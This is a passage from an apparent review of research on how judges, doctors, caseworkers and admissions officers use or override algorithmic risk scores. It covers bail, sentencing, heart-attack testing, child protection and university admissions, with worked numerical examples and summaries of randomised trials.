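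The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record, and gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the 16% of defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, and release for everyone else, mostly with regular check-ins. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, but they did respond to it, as the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to jail.

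The bounds from the records alone were almost useless, because anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges might have done worse than the algorithm, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore fitted lines across judges for a series of score cut-offs, as in the invented example. They used these lines to estimate the algorithm's failure rate at each judge's release rate.

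At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 missed hearings and new offences a year without jailing more people.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the finding that 90% did worse than the algorithm, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, compared with 12. It also depends heavily on the endpoint of the line for all defendants, which implies a misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges had released everybody. The rate among the 83% of defendants who were released was 15.9%, so only about 9% of the jailed defendants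 would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% has a margin of about two points either way, so the rate among the jailed could have been as high as 20%, which would make the judges better than random.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust because many of the judges released nearly everyone at the lower scores, so the lines did not have to extend far. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm, a boosted-tree model with the same inputs, would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and 95% of the judges did worse than it.

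These judges had little chance to notice facts that might justify an override. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A judge who meets defendants and questions them might override more successfully. Because the study compares overriding the algorithm with following it, it can't show whether these judges decided better with the score than they would have without one. A randomised trial can test that.

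### What set the better judges apart

With 62 judges, some will beat the algorithm by luck. Angelova and colleagues therefore split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After adjusting for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the two halves, so the differences between judges were largely stable.

The estimates for single judges were still too noisy to identify the best 10%, which would make it hard for a court to limit overrides to skilled judges. The researchers instead separated the judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 1.5 points. The second group is the "better" group in the comparisons below, although some of its members probably did worse than the algorithm.

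The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Their experience, politics, gender and race did not predict their performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only clear result among several characteristics tested and could easily be due to chance.

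The groups also used the recorded facts in almost the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release defendants on probation or parole than other defendants with the same score. To isolate the effect of everything besides the recorded facts, the researchers used those facts to model each group's decisions, as in the lens model studies, and estimated how much misconduct would have resulted if the judges had followed their group's model.

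The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the city's algorithm. The better judges did better than their model, so their departures from their usual pattern contained useful information. The other judges did worse than their model, and how they used the recorded facts accounted for only 0.7 of the 3.5 percentage points by which they trailed the algorithm. In most lens model studies, an expert's departures from her own average weights add almost nothing to her accuracy. Here the departures made the better judges more accurate and the others less accurate, and an average over all judges would have hidden this difference.

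The reports gave judges several facts that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, although both facts did predict misconduct.

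Weaker judges also seem to have reacted more to unrelated cases. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Another judge usually released that person, and the case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, so reacting to it is a clear example of noise. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. These estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The drop was concentrated among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Across all judges, it was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

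In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, and less on race. They were also less likely to set money bail and more likely to order other conditions, such as addiction treatment or supervision. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as better use of private information. But if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing safer people to release. In that case, an algorithm that recommended the same conditions might match them.

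Records from Harris County, Texas, give an idea of how often judges rely on facts missing from the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises much of each judge's behaviour in a few simple conditions, which differ from judge to judge. Depending on the judge, between 2% and 33% of cases did not fit these conditions. The researchers read the hearing records and arrest forms for a sample of these exceptions and could explain every one by an error in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail the judge mentioned. These decisions were therefore not random, but a judge can have a reason for a decision and still forecast badly, as the weaker judges did when they jailed people who had no telephone.

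### When judges have other aims

The comparisons so far treat every failure as equally bad. The first judge in the invented example prevented about 20 failures by jailing low-scoring people and allowed 29 by releasing high-scoring ones. Suppose that 5 of the 20 would have been assaults and the other 15 missed hearings, while 1 of the 29 was an assault and the other 28 were missed hearings. If she considers an assault ten times as bad as a missed hearing, she prevented 65 units of harm (15 + 50) and allowed 38 (28 + 10). Her overrides were a success by her own standard even though they increased the total number of failures, which makes this a case of omitted payoffs.

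Angelova and colleagues have a good answer to this objection. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Counting only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests gave similar results. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for fairness. The law in that city also allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some judges may have had other aims anyway, but most did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants the researchers examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

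Researchers can sometimes detect a judge's forecasting mistakes without knowing how she weighs one harm against another. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out the conditions. In an illustrative case, defendants face the same charge and differ only in whether they have missed court before. Of those with several missed hearings whom the judge released, 40% failed. Of those with none whom she jailed, comparison with more lenient judges shows that at most 25% would have failed.

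If her forecasts were accurate, she released only people whose risk was below her threshold and jailed only people whose risk was above it. Her threshold would then have to be at least 40% given the first figure, and at most 25% given the second. No threshold fits both, so she must have misjudged how much earlier failures matter. Private information can't explain the conflict, because both figures are averages that already include whatever she knew about each person.

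The argument needs one assumption about her aims, which is that an earlier missed hearing matters to her only as a sign of risk. If she also thinks people with a clean record deserve a stricter warning, she may have a different threshold for each group. Rambachan's method therefore requires the researcher to say which facts may affect a judge's aims and which affect only her forecast. In New York City, it showed that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The 20% is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% found by Angelova and colleagues, who assumed much more about what judges want and asked a different question. A judge can forecast less accurately than an algorithm without making mistakes large enough for Rambachan's test to detect.

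Sentencing judges have more aims than bail judges, and evidence from Virginia suggests that this matters. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined what happened when the state gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

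Virginia's judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants, who often have high scores because young people reoffend more. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 45% chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old convicted of the same crime has a 25% chance. A judge who gives the younger man the shorter sentence may know that he is more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A study that counted only new offences would treat the shorter sentence as a forecasting mistake. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

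The warning applies less to bail, because the law in the cities studied gives judges a narrower task. In sentencing, even an accurate score can achieve less if judges refuse on principle to punish people for being young, because they can then make little use of one of the best predictors of reoffending.

### The effect of a recommendation alone

A judge who changes a decision after seeing an algorithm's output may be responding to the forecast or to the recommendation. Most studies can't separate the two effects because courts usually introduce forecasts and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced them separately, so Albright (2025) could study what the recommendation added in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

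Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges already received a risk level for each defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the tool in use from March 2011 scored defendants from 0 to 24 using twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added the most, at 7 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and judges saw only the level. In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. A new law then recommended no money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and risk was still calculated the same way.

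Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk boundary with those just above it, before and after the law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the law judges set no money bail for 25% of people who scored 13 and 20% of those who scored 14, and that after it they did so for 35% and 20%. The original gap of 5 percentage points reflects the difference between the labels "moderate" and "high". The extra 10 points appeared only when the recommendation was introduced, and are a 40% increase on the original 25%.

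In the real data, the increase near the boundary was also about 40%, and it was about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases overall. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some might previously have ignored. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Changes in bail at that boundary implied that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After she adjusted for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk boundary.

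A second check was limited to people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without an algorithm that these people were low risk, but the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges could face for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people may blame her, but they will blame her less if she followed a rule that the legislature had approved. Nobody blames her for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody finds out. Selective labels therefore give judges a reason to be too strict, as well as making their decisions hard to evaluate.

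Other explanations fit the same facts. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose a model in which a recommendation becomes a reference point, and people dislike bad results more when they have departed from it. In this model they follow recommendations too readily, even when their own information is better, and an algorithm may do more good by sometimes withholding its recommendation. Kentucky's judges may also have felt they should do what the legislature asked. The results show that a recommendation can change decisions without new information about risk, but they don't show why it did so here. A recommendation from a software company might have less influence than one written into law.

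Evidence from elections supports the idea that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges had the same kind of information throughout, so they probably followed the recommendations more often because being seen to release the wrong person would hurt them more just before an election.

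Other changes in recommendations have had effects of a similar size. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where the share of people released fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their algorithm. The algorithm's forecasts changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations accidentally set too high or too low still affected the sentence.

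These findings make it harder to use override rates as evidence about judgement. A judge may follow a recommendation she believes is wrong because it protects her, or override one she believes is right because the protection isn't worth much to her. Judges also differ in how readily they comply, which can affect groups of defendants unequally. In another version of the Kentucky study, Albright reports that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because white defendants received more of the additional lenient decisions. This could happen even if every judge treated both groups alike, provided the judges who complied most heard more cases with white defendants.

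### Tests and treatments in hospitals

Doctors who decide whom to test for a heart attack also create selective labels, since only the patients they test have results. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared emergency doctors' testing decisions with a machine learning model's forecasts. The doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and those patients rarely benefited. The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die.

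If a doctor tests too many people and also misses patients at high risk, this suggests that she is ranking patients badly. Excess caution, or working for a hospital that earns money from tests, would explain only the overtesting. The radiologists studied by Chan and colleagues similarly differed in skill as well as caution. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

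The doctors might still have had good reasons, which the records didn't show, for leaving some high-risk patients untested. The researchers checked this by comparing hospital shifts, because staff on some shifts test more patients than staff on others, and patients have little control over which shift they arrive on. The comparison confirmed both kinds of error. Missing outcomes are also less of a problem here than in bail cases, because an untested patient who has a heart attack will often appear in later medical records, whereas a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court.

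This study concerns unaided decisions. Departures from treatment guidelines are closer to overrides, because the doctor has a rule and chooses not to follow it. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2021) studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners reduce the risk of a stroke but can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors have to decide which patients would benefit overall. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random.

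The word "measurable" leaves some room for doubt, since a doctor may know that an elderly patient falls often or forgets to take pills, which a database may not record. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This may be because expertise helps people recognise when a guideline doesn't suit them, but doctors may also be just as overconfident about their own families as about their patients.

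## Randomised trials in working institutions

The bail studies in the previous section had to estimate what defendants would have done if judges had decided differently. A court or agency can avoid much of this estimation by randomly choosing which cases come with a risk score. If the cases with and without a score then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an effect of making the score available.

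Suppose judges see an algorithm's risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and not in another 1,000. In the first group 150 defendants miss court, compared with 170 in the second. Leaving chance aside, showing judges the score prevented 20 missed hearings per 1,000 cases, an average that includes the cases in which judges ignored it. The trial can't show whether the algorithm alone would have done better, because it decided none of the 2,000 cases. Testing that would require a third group of cases in which the algorithm's recommendation was final, which the law may forbid. Without such a group, researchers have to make further assumptions or settle for a range of possible answers.

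Many trials randomise cases rather than judges, so the same judge decides some cases with a score and some without. This keeps differences between judges from distorting the comparison. But a judge may learn from the scores which facts matter and apply that knowledge to cases without a score, and the trial will then underestimate how much the scores helped her.

### The Dane County trial

The trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the three PSA scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them.

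The judge had other information in every case. A police officer's sworn statement described the incident, the defence lawyer sometimes explained how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had work and family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. According to A2J Lab's *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, both lawyers also received the score whenever the judge did, so the score's effect includes any use they made of it in argument. That summary calls the judge a commissioner, while the published analyses use the term "judge". *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial as an evaluation of one judge.

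The analyses published so far cover 1,891 first-arrest cases from the first year, about 40% of those enrolled. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts:

| Recommendation and decision | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and set | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 | 173 |
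| Cash bail recommended, signature bond set | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the algorithm in about three-quarters of cases when shown its score (right-hand column) and in 70% when not shown it (middle column). Showing the score therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, which could not be seen from records of only the cases with the score.

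The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, so the score did not make the judge stricter or more lenient overall. It moved some people from a signature bond to cash bail and about as many the other way.

### Counting errors when some outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge's accuracy with and without the score. They count cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a false negative if the person then commits one. False positives can't be observed directly because the data don't show what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, a problem known as selective labels.

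Randomisation gets around this, as the counts from Imai and colleagues show:

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row contains the false negatives, which fell by 1.1 percentage points. We can infer the change in false positives from the second row. Because staff in effect assigned the printouts at random, people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond make up the same share of both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either got a signature bond and appears in the second row, or got cash bail and is a false positive. The second row rose by 0.7 points, so false positives must have fallen by 0.7 points, although we can't know how many there were in either group. Total errors therefore fell by about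 1.7 points.

A fall of that size could easily be chance. On these counts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use slightly updated data and adjust for recorded facts about each case, also find no significant change in total errors, false negatives or false positives. They call their estimates relatively precise. The estimates can rule out a large improvement in the judge's accuracy, but probably not one of two or three points. If the remaining cases follow the same pattern, a simple comparison of all the cases would still have a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

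Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men rated as risky. They call this evidence suggestive. Chance affects results more in smaller groups, and only 400 of the 1,891 cases involved women. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The county ended randomisation without waiting for the outcomes, although the researchers had planned to follow cases for two years. In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The county's justice council expected to learn the results of the whole study in January 2024, according to a press release from Dane County CJC (2024), but in their 2025 paper Ben-Michael and colleagues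 still analyse only the interim data and present their results as an illustration of the method.

### The score without the judge

The algorithm never set bail on its own in Dane County, so researchers have to estimate its error rate from the cases in which its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. In the group without printouts, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 195 people who received a signature bond from the judge, and their behaviour on that bond is on record. It recommended a signature bond for another 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail, and how they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

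If, for example, 60 of the 195 had committed a new crime, the algorithm alone would have set cash bail unnecessarily for the other 135. It could have spared at most the 89 people in the second group an unnecessary cash bail, so it would have made at least 46 more false positives than the judge, whatever the missing outcomes were.

It is unclear whether the algorithm would have made more errors in total than the judge. In the first group, it would have avoided 60 false negatives but still made 75 more errors than the judge. In the second group, the difference could be anywhere from 89 fewer errors to 89 more, so the overall difference lies between 14 fewer and 164 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using both halves of the trial. Among people recommended for a signature bond, the judge set cash bail for 11% when shown the score and 15% otherwise, so fewer of the relevant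 outcomes are missing in the half where the judge saw it.

In the actual results for new crime, the algorithm alone would clearly have produced more false positives than the judge, but its total error rate was clearly higher only for non-white defendants. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that the algorithm's total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for defendants as a whole.

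Whether a harsher algorithm is worse depends on how bad it is to impose cash bail unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that, for new crime, the judge was clearly preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. By the threshold formula given earlier, someone who weighs the errors at 1.78 to 1 would set cash bail only when the chance of a new crime is above 64%. That is very high, given that the judges surveyed by Monahan and Silver were prepared to confine people at 26% and cash bail is usually milder than confinement. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the data don't settle which was better. The researchers could not show that the algorithm alone was better than the judge at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

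The researchers also looked for the kinds of case in which showing the judge the score would help. It seemed to help only when the scores for missed court and new crime were fairly high and the algorithm had also flagged a risk of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to decide. It too set cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had none of the information the judge heard from the lawyers.

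### Why the bail studies reached a different answer

Kleinberg et al. and Angelova et al. concluded that algorithms would choose better than most judges whom to release. But the Dane County judge seems to have done at least as well as the algorithm. Much of this conflict may come from how the studies set the algorithm's threshold.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the unadjusted recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. To see how much this difference matters, suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond.

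| | Judge | Algorithm, as strict as the judge | Algorithm, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 | 360 |
| Of these, would have committed a new crime | 90 | 100 | 130 |
| False positives | 160 | 150 | 230 |
| False negatives | 160 | 150 | 120 |
| Total errors | 320 | 300 | 350 |
| New crime among people on a signature bond | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, and makes fewer errors when it is equally strict. With the stricter threshold it makes more errors than the judge, because most of the additional people who get cash bail would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. A researcher who looked only at new crime among people on a signature bond would still think the algorithm had improved. The two ways of counting errors can disagree only when the judge or the algorithm is stricter than the other. The method used in Dane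 County works for any rule, so researchers could apply it to a version of the PSA recommendation that calls for cash bail as often as the judge set it.

The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted theirs to New York's own records, while the PSA's developers used cases from many jurisdictions. This can only be part of the explanation, because the simple points table that Angelova and colleagues studied still did better than most judges.

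The decision-maker in Dane County may resemble the minority of judges in that study who beat the algorithm. The setting also favoured overrides more than that study's brief, mostly paper-based hearings did, because lawyers for both sides could supply facts that the algorithm lacked. With only one decision-maker, the trial cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the setting.

The judge in Dane County chose between a signature bond and cash bail, which also differs from the bail studies' comparison of release with jail. Some people paid their cash bail and went home, and some with a signature bond stayed in jail because another authority wanted them held. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If those conditions prevented some crimes among people on a signature bond, the judge's choices will look safer than they would have been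 without the conditions, and the algorithm's recommendations of cash bail will look needlessly harsh.

An algorithm can be more accurate than a judge and still change little when she sees its score. In Dane County, the printouts raised agreement between judge and algorithm by less than 6 points. Suppose they changed the decision in 6% of cases and the algorithm was right in 60% of those. Total errors would fall by 1.2 points, which is well within the trial's margin of error. The trial's finding of no clear difference is therefore compatible with the algorithm being better than the judge, worse or equally good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude more broadly that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

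### Two scores for the same applicant

Another kind of trial gives every decision-maker a score but randomises which score they see. Lee and colleagues ran one in the admissions office of a selective US university, with 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. They used the two models described earlier, which were equally accurate but placed most applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officer saw.

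This design avoids the ethical problem of lowering some applicants' scores on purpose, which researchers would ordinarily have to do to test whether a lower score hurts an applicant. Each applicant got a genuine score from one of two models the university could reasonably have used, and one of the two happened to be more favourable.

The more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two scores were far apart. This suggests that the choice between two defensible models had little effect on an applicant's chance of admission.

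This could reflect sound judgement. The officers read essays and recommendation letters and could see the academic records. If they had already drawn everything useful from the records that the models relied on, it was right to give the score no weight. Lee and colleagues lean towards this interpretation, describing the score as one input among many in a holistic review.

The same result would appear if nobody had looked at the score. The university introduced the score when applications were rising and many applicants had stopped submitting test results. It was meant to help officers decide which files to read first and to keep them from overlooking strong applicants. No score automatically advanced or rejected anybody, and an officer could use it only to order her reading, or ignore it. The trial had no group of applications without scores, so it cannot show whether having one made any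 difference. The university could learn more by recording when officers open the score and how long they then spend on the file.

The trial also does not show whether the officers' decisions were good, because admission has no agreed right answer to check them against. The result does weaken the fear that officers would follow whatever number they saw. It is less reassuring for a university that hopes its officers will catch a faulty score, because people who ignore all scores will also ignore the accurate ones.

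Lee and colleagues report that Schechtman and colleagues studied a trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University that used an algorithm to help identify students who might need support. By their estimate, advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using context that the algorithm did not have, though this does not show that these choices were better than the algorithm's. The way advisers worked also affected how students fared.

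### A score for child protection teams

The trial with the most encouraging result took place in a US child protection agency. As in Allegheny County, workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills describe teams of about six people who meet on weekday mornings and have minutes to decide each case. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

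The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It used only past child protection records, which the teams could already open. Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score in a sample of 4,681. Teams with access could choose whether to consult it, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

A major strength of the trial is that it measured the outcome with statewide hospital records. Any child can have a hospital record whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the trial avoids the kind of missing outcomes that affected the bail studies. Hospital records also aren't a product of the agency's own decisions, as foster placements are.

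Injury-related hospitalisations were 6 percentage points (29%) lower among children whose teams had access to the score. An index of harm that also included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors was 0.06 standard deviations lower. The share of families investigated did not change, so the teams must have prevented harm by some means other than investigating more families.

A fall of 6 points is surprisingly large. Suppose access to the score led teams to replace a third of their investigations, so that 10% of all reported families got a visit that would otherwise have gone to a different 10%. Even if dropping the other visits did no harm, the new visits would have to lower a child's chance of being hospitalised for an injury by an average of 60 points to produce the 6-point fall. Only about a fifth of children in the group without the score were hospitalised for an injury, so few can have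 had a risk of 60% or more. Either the score changed more than the choice of families to visit, or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

The score also helped in an unexpected way, without leading teams to send more investigators to high-scoring children. Teams with access to it chose children at greater risk of harm than other teams did, whatever the score was, and the children they left alone came to less harm. According to the teams' notes, those with the score paid more attention to every child named in the report, to which adult had custody, and to what was new in the call compared with the family's past. This may explain the gains, which were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, teams did not have to search for it and had more time for the present allegation.

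Like the PSA, the score contained no facts that its users couldn't find for themselves, so it should have been worthless under the model by Amin and colleagues. It could help real teams because they had only minutes to read a long history. A defendant's age and record are quicker to take in than years of reports about several children, which may be one reason the judge in Dane County gained less from the PSA.

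Access to the score also roughly halved the differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. When teams could not see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children. Access made these rates similar, and Grimon and Mills detected no offsetting increase in harm.

Grimon and Mills conclude that the workers and the algorithm were complementary: teams did better with the score than without it, and at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone. The random draw directly supports the first comparison. The second relies on an estimate of the best results the algorithm could have achieved. The teams compare well with that estimate, but it is imprecise. The evidence is firmer for the narrower finding that, among children with high scores, teams with access to the tool picked out some who later came to little harm, so a rule that forced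 an investigation above some score would probably not have helped.

### Supervisors who acted on the highest scores

A second child protection trial also found benefits, but people used the score differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more services and more foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities grew in decisions or outcomes.

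In this trial the supervisors concentrated on the cases the risk score ranked highest, much as its designers would hope. Together, the two trials make it less likely that the first result was a fluke, though they measured different outcomes and the second outcome is weaker. Fewer new reports could mean that children were safer, but could also partly mean that more children had been placed in foster care, because a child in foster care has left the home that prompted the report and new reports about that home become less likely.

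Foster care is also a serious intervention. Suppose that, of every 100 children with the highest scores, access to the score leads to 5 more placements and 8 fewer later reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 8 reports would have concerned real harm, and on how removal affects the 5 children and their families. Hospital records like those used by Grimon and Mills would help with the first question, since they can record injuries to a child in any home. Answering the second would require following the children for years.

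## Rules for who decides and who may override

Staff in both child protection trials could use the score as they saw fit. An institution can give staff less freedom by making the algorithm's recommendation the default, requiring reasons for overrides, limiting the number of overrides, letting the algorithm decide some or all cases, or allowing only certain people to override it.

### Advice, defaults and written reasons

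A score works best as advice when people know roughly which facts it already reflects, and have either information it lacks or too little time to read the whole file. The child protection trials found benefits from using scores this way, while the Dane County trial found no clear change. In experiments, people and algorithms together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People can also stop paying attention to advice, as Virginia's sentencing judges seem to have done over time.

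A default can change decisions even when it adds no information, as it did in Kentucky. An institution that sets a default needs to choose the threshold carefully, because some people, to avoid blame, will follow the recommendation even when they know it is wrong.

Many agencies also make overrides take more work. In Virginia, pretrial officers prepare a report for the judge before a bail hearing and must justify any override of the state's risk tool in a short paragraph. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. One officer never recommended bail for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could blame pretrial staff for a later crime. The officer preferred to let the judge overrule the report. Another thought that homeless heroin users were safer in jail, a concern that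 isn't part of a forecast of missed hearings and arrests.

Having to give a reason may deter officers from overriding without one, but it doesn't improve bad reasons. In US federal probation, more than half of the recorded reasons for discretionary overrides concerned facts already in the score. A supervisor could catch this double counting, but only with time to review the case and a list of what the score includes. Approval rules can also favour one decision over another. In Allegheny County, workers need approval to screen out a call with a mandatory flag, but not to investigate it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still needed to evaluate.

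### A limited number of overrides

Virginia also tells officers to override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations. If most overrides are mistakes, a cap limits the damage. It also forces officers to choose the cases that most deserve an override.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out when an ideal officer with a limited number of overrides would use them. Each override she uses leaves one fewer for later, so she should use one only if the gain exceeds the value of keeping it. If she has one override and two cases left, the value of keeping it is the average gain she can expect from using it in the last case.

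Suppose overriding does no good in half of all cases at two offices. In the first office, it prevents 2.8 units of harm in each of the other cases. In the second, it prevents 1 unit in 40% of cases and 10 units in 10%. The average gain is 1.4 units in both offices. With one override and two cases left, an officer in the first office should override as soon as it would do any good, while an officer in the second should pass up a gain of 1 for the chance of 10. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often the ideal officer overrides depends on how the gains are spread and doesn't change if every gain doubles. Where a few cases matter far more than the rest, officers should therefore save their overrides for those cases, and managers shouldn't assume that unused overrides are a sign of neglect.

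The model assumes that the officer knows how much each override would gain, but most of the evidence on overrides gives reason to doubt this. The paper's data also don't test a cap. They come from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers used professional judgement to assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred a standard rule from the caseworkers' placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

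When the rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send households to a shelter instead if more transitional housing places had recently opened up. The odds were 19% lower when there had been 4.4 more exits from transitional housing (one standard deviation) in the previous week. This fits the model, but also the simpler idea that people respond to shortages. Caseworkers also went against the rule more often on Mondays, perhaps because difficult cases had waited over the weekend.

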